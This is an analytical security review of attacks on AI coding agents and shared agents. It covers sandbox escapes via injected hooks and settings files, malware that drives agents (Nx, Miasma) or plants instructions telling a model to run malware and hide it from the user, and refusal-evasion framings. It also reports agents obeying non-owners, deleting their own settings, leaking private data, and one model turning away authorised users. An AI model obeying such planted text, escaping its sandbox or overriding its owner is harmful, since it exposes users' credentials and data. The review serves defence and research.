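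*Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, Datadog Security Labs' timeline of the tests, lists the versions as Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185, both on a Mac. Later versions may behave differently. Blocking `PATH` alone would not solve the problem, because other variables affect what Python, Node.js or the shell loads at startup, and any program can define its own. Datadog concludes that a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete.

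The company sells software that monitors coding agents, so it has an interest in finding that manual checks fail. Still, attackers already use this approach against code editors. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. Visual Studio Code then ran a task defined in the project.

### A settings file written from inside the sandbox

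In the cases so far, the dangerous file came with the project. CVE-2026-25725 allowed code inside Claude Code's sandbox to create such a file if it did not exist when the session started.

On Linux, the sandbox uses bubblewrap, which gives commands a restricted view of the file system. Claude Code made the shared project file read-only inside the sandbox, but only if the file already existed when the sandbox started. Most projects start without one. When the file was missing, Claude Code left the surrounding `.claude` folder writable, although it did protect the project local file.

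In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber explain how an attacker could use this. Suppose the developer turns on the sandbox and lets the agent run a project's tests, one of which is malicious. The malicious test can't write outside the permitted folders, but it can create the missing settings file and put a hook in it. Nothing visible happens in that session. The next time the developer starts Claude Code in the folder, the harness loads the file and runs the hook outside the sandbox.

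Anthropic received the report on January 5, 2026 and released a fix on January 21. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the official vulnerability record, lists 2.1.2 as the fixed version and noted no known exploitation when it was published on February 6. It cites Anthropic's advisory. OSV's copy, *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. According to CVELogic's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*, installations with automatic updates have received the fix.

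Other agents had the same weakness. Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate found that Codex's file-writing tool could create the project's missing `.codex` configuration folder without asking. A setting in that folder names a command that Codex runs after each turn, outside the sandbox. OpenAI closed the report, replying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to this configuration need approval. The researchers answered that no approval prompt appeared when the folder didn't exist yet, and say they received no response.

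The first part of OpenAI's reply is weak because prompt injection was only one way for an attacker to get the file written, and a sandbox is supposed to limit the damage when an agent is already doing something harmful. The second part disputes the facts, and the researchers' demonstration supports their account.

In Gemini CLI, the sandbox allowed writes to the user's own settings folder, so a planted hook would run in every project, not just the one where the attack began. The researchers told Google on January 7, 2026 and published on April 7 without having seen a fix. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of the problem in Cursor, which reads Claude Code's hook files for compatibility. An agent in Cursor's sandbox could write such a file, and Cursor ran the hook outside the sandbox at the end of the turn. Cursor fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2026-48124, in version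 3.0.0. Cohen suggests judging a file by whether anything outside the sandbox will later execute it. Checking whether the agent may write to the project folder is less useful, because an agent needs that access to edit code.

### What the user agreed to

Utevsky reported to Anthropic that a project could still approve its own MCP servers once the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic declined the report. It considers clicking "Yes, I trust this folder" to be consent to everything in the project's configuration, a position that Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* also describes. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are consenting to.

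There is a good argument for Anthropic's position if the developer is ready to run the project's code. A developer who trusts a project usually intends to run it, and `npm test` already executes whatever the project's author put in the test script, so an attacker who controls the project could wait for the developer to run the tests. Shared settings are also useful to teams, who would gain little from approving the same hooks on every laptop. The argument does not cover someone who opens a project to read it, or to ask an agent whether it looks safe, because that person has not yet decided to run the code.

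The trust dialog does little to help. In version 2.1.129, which Utevsky tested, users see the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The dialog doesn't mention MCP servers, and the word "here" suggests a limit that doesn't exist, because an MCP server can reach anything the user's account can. An earlier dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and included an option to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. Anthropic removed both in version 2.1. The earlier dialog appears to be the one Anthropic introduced after Check Point's report on hooks, which would mean that Anthropic fixed that vulnerability by changing a dialog's wording and later removed the new wording.

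Utevsky compared the dialogs in four tools. Copilot's was as general as Claude Code's. Cursor's warned about MCP servers without listing them, while Gemini CLI's listed each one by name. In all four, the option to trust the folder was the default, so the user only had to press Enter to accept it. Gemini CLI's dialog gives the most detail, but a server's author chooses its name, and a malicious server can have the same name as a popular testing tool. To judge a server, the user would need to know which program it starts and what that program does.

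When a project tried to turn on the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code already showed a separate, fuller warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default. Utevsky considers a project's MCP servers more dangerous than that mode because they start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the extra warning was an additional layer of defence. That may explain the difference, but a user who saw both dialogs would reasonably conclude that the one without a red warning was safer to accept.

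Anthropic has since documented a separate approval prompt for servers in `.mcp.json`, and says that some sessions skip it. Such a prompt gives users a better chance to refuse a server, as long as the project's own files can't be used to approve it.

A developer who inspects the files before starting the agent could easily spot some attacks, such as a hook that downloads a program. Datadog provides a search for common settings that start programs, but warns that finding nothing doesn't prove a project safe. The reviewer has to check every hook, server, variable and script, because missing a single malicious one is enough for an attack to succeed. The developer also can't use Claude Code for this inspection without first accepting the dialog.

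Even a perfect inspection covers only the files that exist at the time. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a maintainer who trusted their own project months ago and now switches to a branch containing a stranger's proposed change. The branch adds an MCP server, which starts when the maintainer opens Claude Code to review the change. Immersive reports that no new prompt appeared. That was in August, and the approval prompt that Anthropic now documents may change the result. But Anthropic told Immersive that trust covers anything the user later checks out into the folder, including other branches, as it does in Visual Studio Code. The user therefore agrees to trust files that nobody has written yet, and can't make an informed decision about them however carefully they consider the dialog.

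Immersive proposes that Claude Code store fingerprints of the configuration files when the user grants trust, and ask again if any of them change. Codex already does this for hook definitions. With this check, the maintainer would see that `.mcp.json` had changed before anything ran. The check would miss changes to the scripts that the configuration calls, and Immersive concedes that some users would click through the extra prompts. The check would still clearly help the maintainer, who currently may get no warning.

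Nobody sees a trust dialog on an automated build server. Utevsky found that Anthropic's official GitHub action, which runs Claude Code on these servers, skips the trust step and enables a project's MCP servers automatically. A stranger could therefore propose a change that runs code on the build server and reads its credentials before anyone has reviewed the change. The person who set up the action chose to run Claude Code, but had no chance to judge a change that arrived later.

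For unfamiliar projects on a developer's own machine, Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a folder as permission to run the project's setup script, and opening the project in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Trusting the folder by mistake then doesn't expose the keys in the developer's home folder, although the project itself is no safer.

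## Malware running under the user's account

Most published policies exclude malware on a developer's everyday machine, because taking over the agent gives the malware no new access there. Attackers have still targeted installed agents. Some start the agent and give it orders. Others edit its settings so that it runs their code later, or copy the credentials and memory it keeps on disk. The model can refuse an order, but it isn't involved when a program edits a settings file, and once an attacker has copied a login, nothing on the laptop can prevent its use elsewhere.

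### Orders to an installed agent

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with millions of weekly downloads. On August 26, 2025, an attacker began publishing malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025), by the security company Snyk, traces the attack to a flaw in Nx's automated build process that exposed the maintainers' publishing token. Claude Code probably wrote the flawed code. According to Snyk's summary, the malicious versions were online for about five hours and twenty minutes, but according to the timeline it reproduces, npm removed them after a little over four hours. The longer figure matches the time at which access to the Nx organisation was revoked.

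Installing one of these versions ran a script with the developer's permissions. On Windows the script stopped at once. On a Mac or Linux machine, its own code collected environment variables and the victim's GitHub and npm tokens. The script also checked for three AI command-line tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might hold secrets. The script then read the listed files itself and uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also changed the terminal's startup files so that the computer shut down whenever the victim opened a new terminal.

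The attack didn't need prompt injection because the malware sent its request through the channel the user normally uses, and the operating system identified the malware as the user. Developers often start agents from their own scripts, so the harness had little reason to treat this request differently.

The fullest figures come from *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz. The title refers to the repositories that the malware created. Wiz found that the first phase of the attack publicly leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 unique, verified secrets. It collected data on more than a thousand of these cases to work out how much the AI tools had contributed. The figures below each have a different base, so multiplying them together would be meaningless.

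| What Wiz measured | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI command-line tool installed | About half | All victims |
| Requests that the model refused | Almost a quarter | Interactions with Claude |
| Searches that the default folder limit stopped | Almost a quarter | Interactions with Gemini |
| AI search succeeded in getting data out | Under a quarter | Cases |
| Unique valid secrets found | Under 100 | More than 20,000 leaked files |

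Wiz does not say which cases the fourth row counts. It saw leaked files in 250 cases, affecting 225 users, and 250 out of more than a thousand would fit that row. A "success" there may have been of little use to the attacker, because in many cases the agent searched only the folder where Nx was installed, and the malware uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files each time.

The AI search was therefore a small part of the theft. The figure of under 100 secrets comes from Wiz's sample and the figure of over 2,000 from the whole leak, so their ratio is only a rough estimate. But every victim in the first phase lost at least a GitHub token, which the script needed to create the repository, and ordinary code collected those tokens without a model. Most of the secrets the AI search found were for AI services and cloud platforms. Early versions of the request asked for cryptocurrency wallets, but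 Wiz saw no successful theft of those.

The attacker also used the tokens in two later phases. In the second phase, the attacker made more than 6,700 private repositories public from at least 480 compromised accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. Those repositories held thousands more valid credentials. In the third phase, which began on August 31, the attacker used two compromised users' accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. GitHub had removed the original leaks quickly, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. After GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, about 5% still worked.

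### Why most of the AI searches failed

Some searches failed by chance, because the victim's AI account had run out of credit, a login no longer worked, or an MCP configuration was faulty. Others failed because of controls, even though the attacker already had access to the victim's user account.

The refusals are the most interesting of these, because model providers build them against users who intend harm, and here the user was the victim. The model had no way to detect this, since the request to search for sensitive files came from a valid login, but Claude still declined in almost a quarter of its interactions. Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly, while Gemini refused less often. Wiz linked refusals especially to a version of the request that described the task as authorised penetration testing, meaning an agreed attempt to break into a system. The refusals worked because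 the model did not accept this claim of permission, which a designer who sees the user only as a potential victim would trust.

Gemini CLI's default restriction of file access to the working folder worked because the malware had not planned for it. Claude Code requires approval before it enters the mode that skips permission prompts, and Wiz lists this requirement among the recurring obstacles. Software on the victim's machine enforces both restrictions, so malware running under the same account may be able to change them. The model's refusal happens on the provider's servers, which the malware cannot access.

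Neither kind of control was reliable. Most of the Claude interactions did not end in refusal, and the attacker kept revising the request, through at least three versions across the malicious releases. Wiz doesn't report a refusal rate for each version, so its figures don't show whether the attacker was getting better at avoiding refusals. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the Nx figures are a poor guide to how well such a search would work now.

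Even so, the Nx case weakens one argument for leaving local malware out of a threat model, namely that malware can remove checks inside the harness. The Nx malware mostly didn't remove them, and some checks reduced what the attacker got, though a better-prepared attacker could have defeated them. Such checks are worth keeping even if vendors can't guarantee that they will work.

### Settings that run the malware again

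The Nx malware used the agent once, during installation. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma instead set up the agent to start the malware. A worm is malware that copies itself to new victims, and Miasma spread using the GitHub tokens it stole. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes how Miasma and its predecessor, Mini Shai-Hulud, make themselves hard to remove. Both search the developer's home folder for AI tools' settings files and add a session-start hook that points to a stored copy of the worm, so the worm runs again each time the developer starts the agent. The developer's existing hooks keep working, so nothing seems wrong.

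Folder trust does not stop the worm, because it covers settings that come with a project and the worm writes to the user's own settings. Codex's review of new hooks might at least alert the developer to the change, unless the malware could also edit the record of approved hooks.

For tools that rely on written instruction files, the worm adds text telling the model to run the malware and not mention it to the user. This method is weaker than a hook because the text works only if the model follows it, while a hook runs regardless. Tenable doesn't report how often models followed the text.

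Dataminr (2026) counts 32 compromised Red Hat packages and 57 others in the campaign since May 29. Tenable gives the same total, at least 89, but dates the attacks to three waves from June 1 to June 5. Only the third wave changed agent settings. On June 9, someone published what they claimed was the complete Miasma toolkit, including code aimed at 15 AI coding agents, making it available to other attackers.

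Miasma also got past a check that could have caught the Nx attack. The malicious Nx versions lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, and Snyk recommended that developers check for provenance before installing. Miasma's packages had valid provenance at a high level of assurance. The record accurately described the build process, but the attacker had got into that process.

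Morphisec points out that removing the infected package does not remove the hook. Reinstalling the agent may not help either. According to Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools*, reinstalling Claude Code leaves the old settings file in place, so the worm runs again in the first new session. Each stored copy of the worm is also encrypted differently, which defeats scanners that look for a known fingerprint.

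Fogel (2026), writing for Pillar Security, describes how a later variant, Hades, used one stolen GitHub token to add the same kind of agent settings to every repository the victim could change. A colleague who cloned one of those repositories and opened it in an AI coding tool could then run the worm without installing any package. Several of the hooks ran with no prompt. Fogel says Hades reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June, and Dataminr says Miasma was responsible for disabling 73, so they are probably describing the same event under two names.

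A program that can edit these settings files already has shell access, so Tenable overstates the threat when it argues that control of them gives an attacker "something more powerful than shell access". Malware has also long used scheduled tasks and login scripts to restart itself. The hook's advantages are more modest: it sits in a file that few people check, it looks like a developer's own configuration, and it can spread to the rest of the team through a shared repository.

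Tenable also describes a malicious package whose code was surrounded by text about weapons of mass destruction, intended to make an AI-based scanner refuse to analyse the file. Model refusals, which had obstructed the Nx malware, helped to hide this attack. Tenable advises treating a scanner's refusal as a warning and sending the file to a tool that doesn't use a model.

With Miasma, malware changed the agent's settings, but an attacker can also try to get the agent to change its own settings and install the malware. In October 2026, an instruction file appeared in the Downloads folder of a Forever Security customer. The file contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to an MCP server of the attacker's choosing and install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Forever's product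 blocked the package, and that in the company's own tests Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Codex followed such a file only in a folder it trusted, but the Downloads folder counted as trusted once the user had worked there.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

An attacker can also replace part of the agent's software. The AI code editor Cursor runs its own marketplace for extensions, which add features to the editor. On October 29, 2026, that marketplace served tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code in them tried to set up lasting access to the user's computer through SSH, a standard remote login protocol.

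OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before any conversation with Claude, and that the rest of the extension was unchanged. The agent itself played no part in the attack. Hall (2026) notes in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that extensions have the permissions of the editor and of the person running it. The attacker could have used that access to read prompts or fake approvals, but instead installed an ordinary backdoor and used Claude Code mainly for its trusted name.

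The backdoor mostly failed. It needed the computer's SSH service to be running, and turning that on requires administrator rights, which the extension didn't have on most Windows and Mac machines. The code also had bugs. Hall found that on a Mac, it misread the error message about missing rights and never tried to turn the service on. The separation between ordinary users and administrators therefore gave some protection even after the user's account was compromised.

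The code still installed the attacker's login key on affected machines, along with a program that kept trying to connect to the attacker's server. It also sent the attacker details such as the user's email address and the names of environment variables, though not their values. Uninstalling the extension leaves the key and the program behind. Cursor had the server taken offline, which cut off the connection.

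Early accounts disagreed about which channels had carried the malware.

- **Open VSX**, the open marketplace from which Cursor takes extensions: OpenSourceMalware named it as the source on October 30. Hall's analysis originally did so as well, then changed to Cursor's marketplace. Cursor has since established that Open VSX never had the malware.
- **Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace and npm**: Hall wrote that versions numbered 2.1.313 had been withdrawn there too, and OpenSourceMalware listed the Microsoft version as a threat as a precaution. Microsoft said that neither channel had distributed the malicious copies, according to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. A withdrawal does not show that a version was infected.
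- **Cursor's marketplace**: this was the only affected channel. The attacker put the copies directly into its cache, the store from which it serves downloads.

Cursor first listed only version 2.1.313 as affected and added 2.1.312 the next day. Its figure of 5,000 users is an upper limit because it includes everyone who requested the affected cached versions that day.

The copies carried Anthropic's genuine extension name, so they looked like an official release to the editor and, at first, to the researchers. Cursor installs extension updates automatically unless the user turns that off, so even developers who had carefully chosen the real extension months earlier could receive the tampered one without doing anything.

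The attacker had got in through old records of coding agents at work. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, and used it to copy agent traces, mostly from 2025. A small number of these traces still contained credentials, including API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. The credentials in the traces gave the attacker access to some of Cursor's internal online tools, and data from an internal system included the credential for the marketplace cache. An agent's history can contain working credentials long after the user has forgotten them.

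### Stolen keys and memories

OpenClaw stores its history, settings and keys on the user's computer. An infostealer is malware that collects passwords and other valuable data and sends them to its operator. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported a live infection in which one had copied the OpenClaw files.

The stolen files included the main settings file, which held the token for OpenClaw's gateway, and a device file, which held the private key that authenticates the user's device. They also included several text files containing the agent's instructions and its memory of past work.

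The malware used a broad routine that collected files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, including OpenClaw's. It had no module specifically for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer sold since 2018. An older, general-purpose tool could therefore steal an agent's credentials because they were stored in ordinary files.

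What the thief could do with the stolen files depends on the victim's setup. The gateway token would allow a remote connection if the gateway was reachable from outside, or let the thief pose as the user's own client. Either way, the thief would be on the trusted side of OpenClaw's only boundary. Many gateways are reachable. SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News. The private key might let a thief pass as the victim's device and reach paired services. Hudson Rock presents these as risks and doesn't report that anyone used the stolen files.

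The description of the theft as taking the agent's "soul" comes from the name of one of the files, and makes routine file theft sound stranger than it was. The memory files are a more serious concern because Hudson Rock expects them to contain daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. The victim can replace the token and the key but can't take back these records, which a thief could use to write convincing messages to the people mentioned in them.

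Hudson Rock predicted that infostealer developers would build modules for AI agents. By June, attackers had code that targeted 15 agents by name, though Miasma used it to change settings as well as to support ordinary credential theft. Miasma itself began with an infostealer. Tenable traces it to a developer's credential that sat in logs of stolen data for seven weeks before anyone used it. A theft can therefore lead to a much larger attack well after the malware is gone from the first victim's machine. Some buyers of stolen AI logins only want to use the model, often to harm others.

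### What an agent adds to an ordinary infection

An agent gives malware no new permissions on the machine. For example, the Cursor backdoor ran inside an AI tool, but this didn't give it administrator rights, so it couldn't turn on remote login.

Agents do, however, encourage people to put more within the account's reach. To be useful, an agent needs logins for email, chat, code and cloud services that work without someone typing a password each time. In the running example, the work laptop already held cloud keys before the agent was installed. The agent adds its own login, tokens for any MCP servers the developer has connected, and session records that may include a password the developer once pasted. Much of an infected laptop's value to an attacker now depends on how much of this the agent has stored.

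Flexible search has so far been a more doubtful benefit to attackers. A model can search an unfamiliar machine using a description of what to find, whereas a script looks only where its author expected secrets to be. Wiz notes that this flexibility and the chance of avoiding detection appeal to attackers, but that the results are less consistent because more conditions must be met and more things can fail. The Nx attack supported this, although it was a limited test because the agents only had to list files. An agent with time to read the files might work out which of several keys opens the customers' servers, which would be much more useful to an attacker than another list.

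The best-supported advantage for malware may be that its activity blends in with the agent's. Coding agents routinely read many files, run commands and send large amounts of text to an AI provider, so malware that does the same stands out less. Tenable reports that the servers controlling the worm posed as Anthropic's own address, which makes stolen data hard to tell from Claude Code traffic unless a company inspects what its developers send. Fogel found that the worm forged "claude" as the author of its code changes, which a reviewer could easily overlook in a team whose agents really do make such changes.

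Using an agent also carries a risk for the attacker, because the request has to go to the provider, which can refuse it and may keep a record. A script that searches the disk by itself leaves no record with an outside company. But the provider sees the request coming from the victim's account. If it responds as it would to a malicious customer, it bans the developer or the developer's employer, and the attacker moves on to the next victim.

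Agents also make cleaning up harder. Tenable advises anyone who has installed an untrusted package to replace their GitHub tokens immediately, before confirming an infection. The Nx tokens that still worked a day later show why speed matters. But Fogel warns that Hades carries a wiper, which destroys data if the victim revokes the stolen token carelessly. Cursor's instructions for its own incident give a safer order: isolate the machine, remove the malware and everything it left running, and then replace the credentials from a computer the attacker hasn't touched. After Miasma, the second step has to include the agent's settings and instruction files, both in the home folder and in every repository that the stolen token could change.

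## Several people behind one agent or account

A colleague may be able to use an agent just by sending it a message, whereas malware must first get onto the agent's machine. A team can connect one OpenClaw agent to a chat channel so that everyone in the channel can give it instructions, and some families and companies share a single login to an AI service. In both cases, the software may accept requests from someone who has no right to the mail or files the agent can open.

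### Three colleagues and one agent

Suppose a manager, a developer and a payroll clerk share an agent on an office computer. The manager has connected a work mailbox, the developer has connected the team's code repository, and the clerk has given the agent access to a payroll folder. Company rules also let the manager read the repository.

| Person | What they may reach directly | Through the agent, with no check on the requester | Through the agent, with a check |
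|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Mailbox, repository | Mailbox, repository, payroll | Mailbox, repository |
| Developer | Repository | Mailbox, repository, payroll | Repository |
| Payroll clerk | Payroll | Mailbox, repository, payroll | Payroll |

Let $P_i$ be what person $i$ may reach directly, and $C$ everything the group has connected to the agent. If the agent checks each requester's permissions, member $i$ reaches only $C \cap P_i$, but without that check every member reaches all of $C$. Each new connection then extends everyone's access, and the least trustworthy member can read and act through whatever the most privileged one connected. For example, a developer could have the agent send a message from a manager's mailbox, and the recipient would see the manager's address. Because $P_i$ is defined for people and not accounts, a developer's request for a salary they may not see directly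 would make the agent a confused deputy under the formal definition.

Building the check is harder than drawing up the table, because the software must reliably identify who made each request and control copies of the data as well as the originals. If the clerk asks for a summary of overtime payments, the figures enter the conversation history. The developer might then get them by asking what the agent did that morning, without opening the payroll folder. A shell tool can also bypass a check that covers only the payroll tool, because the agent's commands run under an operating-system account that can read the folder.

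Handing work to another agent creates a further gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that agents often describe the work in ordinary language, so the receiving agent can't tell which details the sender included on purpose and which it should have removed.

### A session label is not a login

OpenClaw gives each conversation a session key, which the gateway uses to route a developer's messages to the right conversation. The key doesn't prove that the developer sent a message or determine what the developer may do. OpenClaw calls it "a routing selector, not an authorization token", and closes reports of missing per-user checks when the reporter has mistaken the key for a credential.

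By default, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on its gateway, including other people's transcripts. If the three colleagues each have their own session on one gateway, the developer could ask about the clerk's conversation from a separate session. Sandboxing the developer's session would stop this, but it wouldn't hide the developer's own transcript from colleagues whose sessions run outside a sandbox. An operator can narrow the setting, but OpenClaw doesn't count the default as a vulnerability.

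A credential can authorise a person only if it belongs to that person. If all three colleagues log in with the gateway's shared password, the gateway cannot identify which of them has connected. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* explains that password logins carry no verified identity and count as trusted operator access. A login through a service that verifies each person, such as the private-network software Tailscale, gives the gateway a name it can attach limits to.

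Administrators set those limits through named roles. A role can restrict whose sessions a person sees, which agents they may run and which operations their connection may perform. It can only take permissions away. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, the role boundary stays off until an administrator configures it.

The strongest protection in a role is a required sandbox. It gives each person a separate environment, and if the sandbox can't start, the session fails instead of running on the host. This would keep the developer's commands away from the payroll folder, provided the clerk hadn't put the folder in the agent's shared workspace, which can remain readable. But OpenClaw also lists what roles leave shared:

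- Permission to view other people's sessions exposes their full transcripts, including what tools returned. The sample guest role in the documentation has this permission, so a developer with that role could read payroll figures in the clerk's session. OpenClaw advises keeping sensitive work in draft sessions.
- Anyone with general read permission can see diagnostic records about who ran what across the whole gateway.
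- General write permission lets a person invoke tools across the gateway, so limits on sessions don't confine it.
- Some software runs outside the required sandbox. If the gateway uses Claude's command-line program to run the model, for example, that program manages its own tools on the host.

OpenClaw recommends that people who don't trust one another use separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. The clerk's gateway would then hold the payroll access, and the manager's would hold the mailbox login. The developer's agent would have neither, so no request could make it use them. The separate accounts matter because two gateways under one account could still read each other's files. OpenClaw also has an experimental tool that gives each tenant a container with its own credentials and network.

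With separate agents, the group loses the shared context that made a common agent attractive. If the manager wants a report that draws on payroll data, the clerk has to send the figures. That is an advantage with payroll, because a person who knows the rules decides what to release. Three colleagues who already have access to all the same files would gain much less from separate agents.

### Asking the model to tell people apart

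A team could instead keep one agent and tell the model who may see what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 26 models in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The usual chat format has a single slot for the user, so the researchers wrote each sender's name into the text. The model controlled access to a resource, such as a salary database, and had a list of the people authorised to see it. Simulated users then asked for the contents, and some falsely claimed permission or applied pressure.

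Each model received a privacy score for withholding information from unauthorised people and a usefulness score for helping authorised ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, so it protected the data partly by turning away people who were entitled to it. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did better overall, with 98.1 and 92.9. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 began at 99.7 for privacy but fell to 91.1 by the tenth round, a decline that a test of single questions would have missed.

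An average score can also hide how often a model leaks information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, ended with a privacy score of 77.8, but 36% of its conversations included at least one unauthorised disclosure. A single disclosure from a payroll folder may be enough to cause harm.

The presence of other people in the conversation also affected the results, and the effect differed between models. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when legitimate users were present but leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected the data better when alone with the attacker. Testing an agent in a group channel therefore reveals little about how it behaves in private messages.

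These tests used artificial people and conversations, and stronger models have come out since. Yang and colleagues still have good reason to recommend authorisation checks outside the model, because even a high-scoring model sometimes makes the wrong decision.

*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes one such check, in which the harness compares each outgoing reply with the protected values and replaces the reply if it contains one the requester may not see. The check looks for exact text, ignoring capitalization, so a rounded salary or a paraphrase could get through. Denying the agent access to the folder when it works for the developer would be safer, because the model then couldn't read the files and paraphrase them.

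### Orders from people who are not the owner

Experiments with real people giving orders to someone else's agent are less common than tests of hostile documents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that the evidence concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools. The selected studies gave less coverage to threats between people and agents.

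In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week experiment with six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, memory files, Discord accounts and a shell with no restrictions on tools. Each agent had an owner, but other people could message it too. Twenty researchers then tried to make the agents misbehave.

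The agents carried out most requests from non-owners unless something looked plainly harmful. They listed, created and transferred files for people who had no connection with the owner and gave no clear reason. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly of messages unrelated to the researcher, and later the text of nine unrelated emails.

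Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's mail. When asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. Jarvis seems to have judged each request by how sensitive it sounded. It should have checked whether the requester was allowed to read the mailbox, which would have led it to refuse both requests.

Non-owners can also harm the owner in ways other than exposing private information. One non-owner asked the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its email setup and did so once the non-owner agreed. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and the owner had to set up the email again, but the secret stayed in the online mailbox.

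In another test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the existing channel, Ash noticed the deception because the researcher's permanent user ID still differed from the owner's. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the researcher as the owner. It then followed orders to delete its memory and settings files and to give someone else administrative access. The display name was no better than a session label at identifying the owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. Having the harness compare the ID before the model receives the message would be safer still, because the model couldn't then overlook a mismatch.

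Some defences worked, though not always for good reasons. Two agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. But they checked the claim by asking through that same Discord account, where an impostor could have answered just as well. An owner who really had lost the account could not have convinced them.

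The agents Doug and Mira had the same owner and ran on the same model, but when a researcher asked both to move a file, Doug refused and Mira did it. Doug later warned Mira about the researcher, and they agreed on a stricter policy. This helped, but a company can't rely on two copies of a model to set its access rules.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often each one happens. Their setup was also permissive, and the version of OpenClaw they used had bugs. OpenClaw doesn't support sharing an agent among people who distrust each other, so the experiment mostly shows what happens when someone does it anyway. OpenClaw can require unknown senders to pair before they reach the agent, which would have kept out strangers. Pairing wouldn't help against the developer in the payroll example, whom the team has already admitted.

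### One login for several people

A shared agent can receive each person's messages under a different name, but with a shared login, the provider has one account holder on record and usually can't tell who is typing.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts for AI services, mostly ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. Of those surveyed, 45% shared with family, 26% with friends and 23% with coworkers. About a fifth didn't know how many people used the account. Some employers let departments of up to thirty people use one subscription. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and surveyed only people who shared accounts, so the figures don't show how common sharing is.

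Conversation history was the most obvious problem. Participants mentioned privacy more often than any other rule, but 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted reading other people's chats. Doing so often left no record, so the others couldn't find out. One married couple disagreed about whether their rules allowed it.

People who share an account may not know each other. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a study of Saudi families and teachers, reports that people bought shared ChatGPT subscriptions through social media and local online shops. They then found intimate information from earlier users, including medical records and family messages in some shared histories. Parents also shared accounts with their children to see what the children asked.

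Saved memory is harder to notice because it can affect an answer without appearing as an old conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT may save details without being asked, although the company trains it not to save sensitive ones unless the user asks. On a shared login, a detail one person mentioned could shape the advice another receives. Deleting the original chat may not remove the memory if the service stores it separately.

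Connecting other accounts to a shared login increases the risk further. If one member of a family connects a mailbox, anyone else who uses the login may be able to search it or send mail from it. This exposes more than old chats do, because chats contain only what someone chose to type, while the mailbox includes messages its owner never showed to the AI service. None of these studies measured this, because they dealt mainly with chat, but it follows from how the connection works. The payroll table applies here too, except that the service has even less information for filling in the last column.

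Separate logins solve most of this problem when the people involved want to keep their affairs separate and can each afford a subscription. They don't help if one person insists on access to another's account.

### An attacker who lives in the house

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "UI-bound adversary" (UI for user interface) for an attacker who passes the login check and then uses the device or account through its ordinary screens and menus, needing no malware or extra privileges. The study drew on focus groups with 39 survivors of intimate partner abuse and interviews with 50 professionals who helped survivors in New York City.

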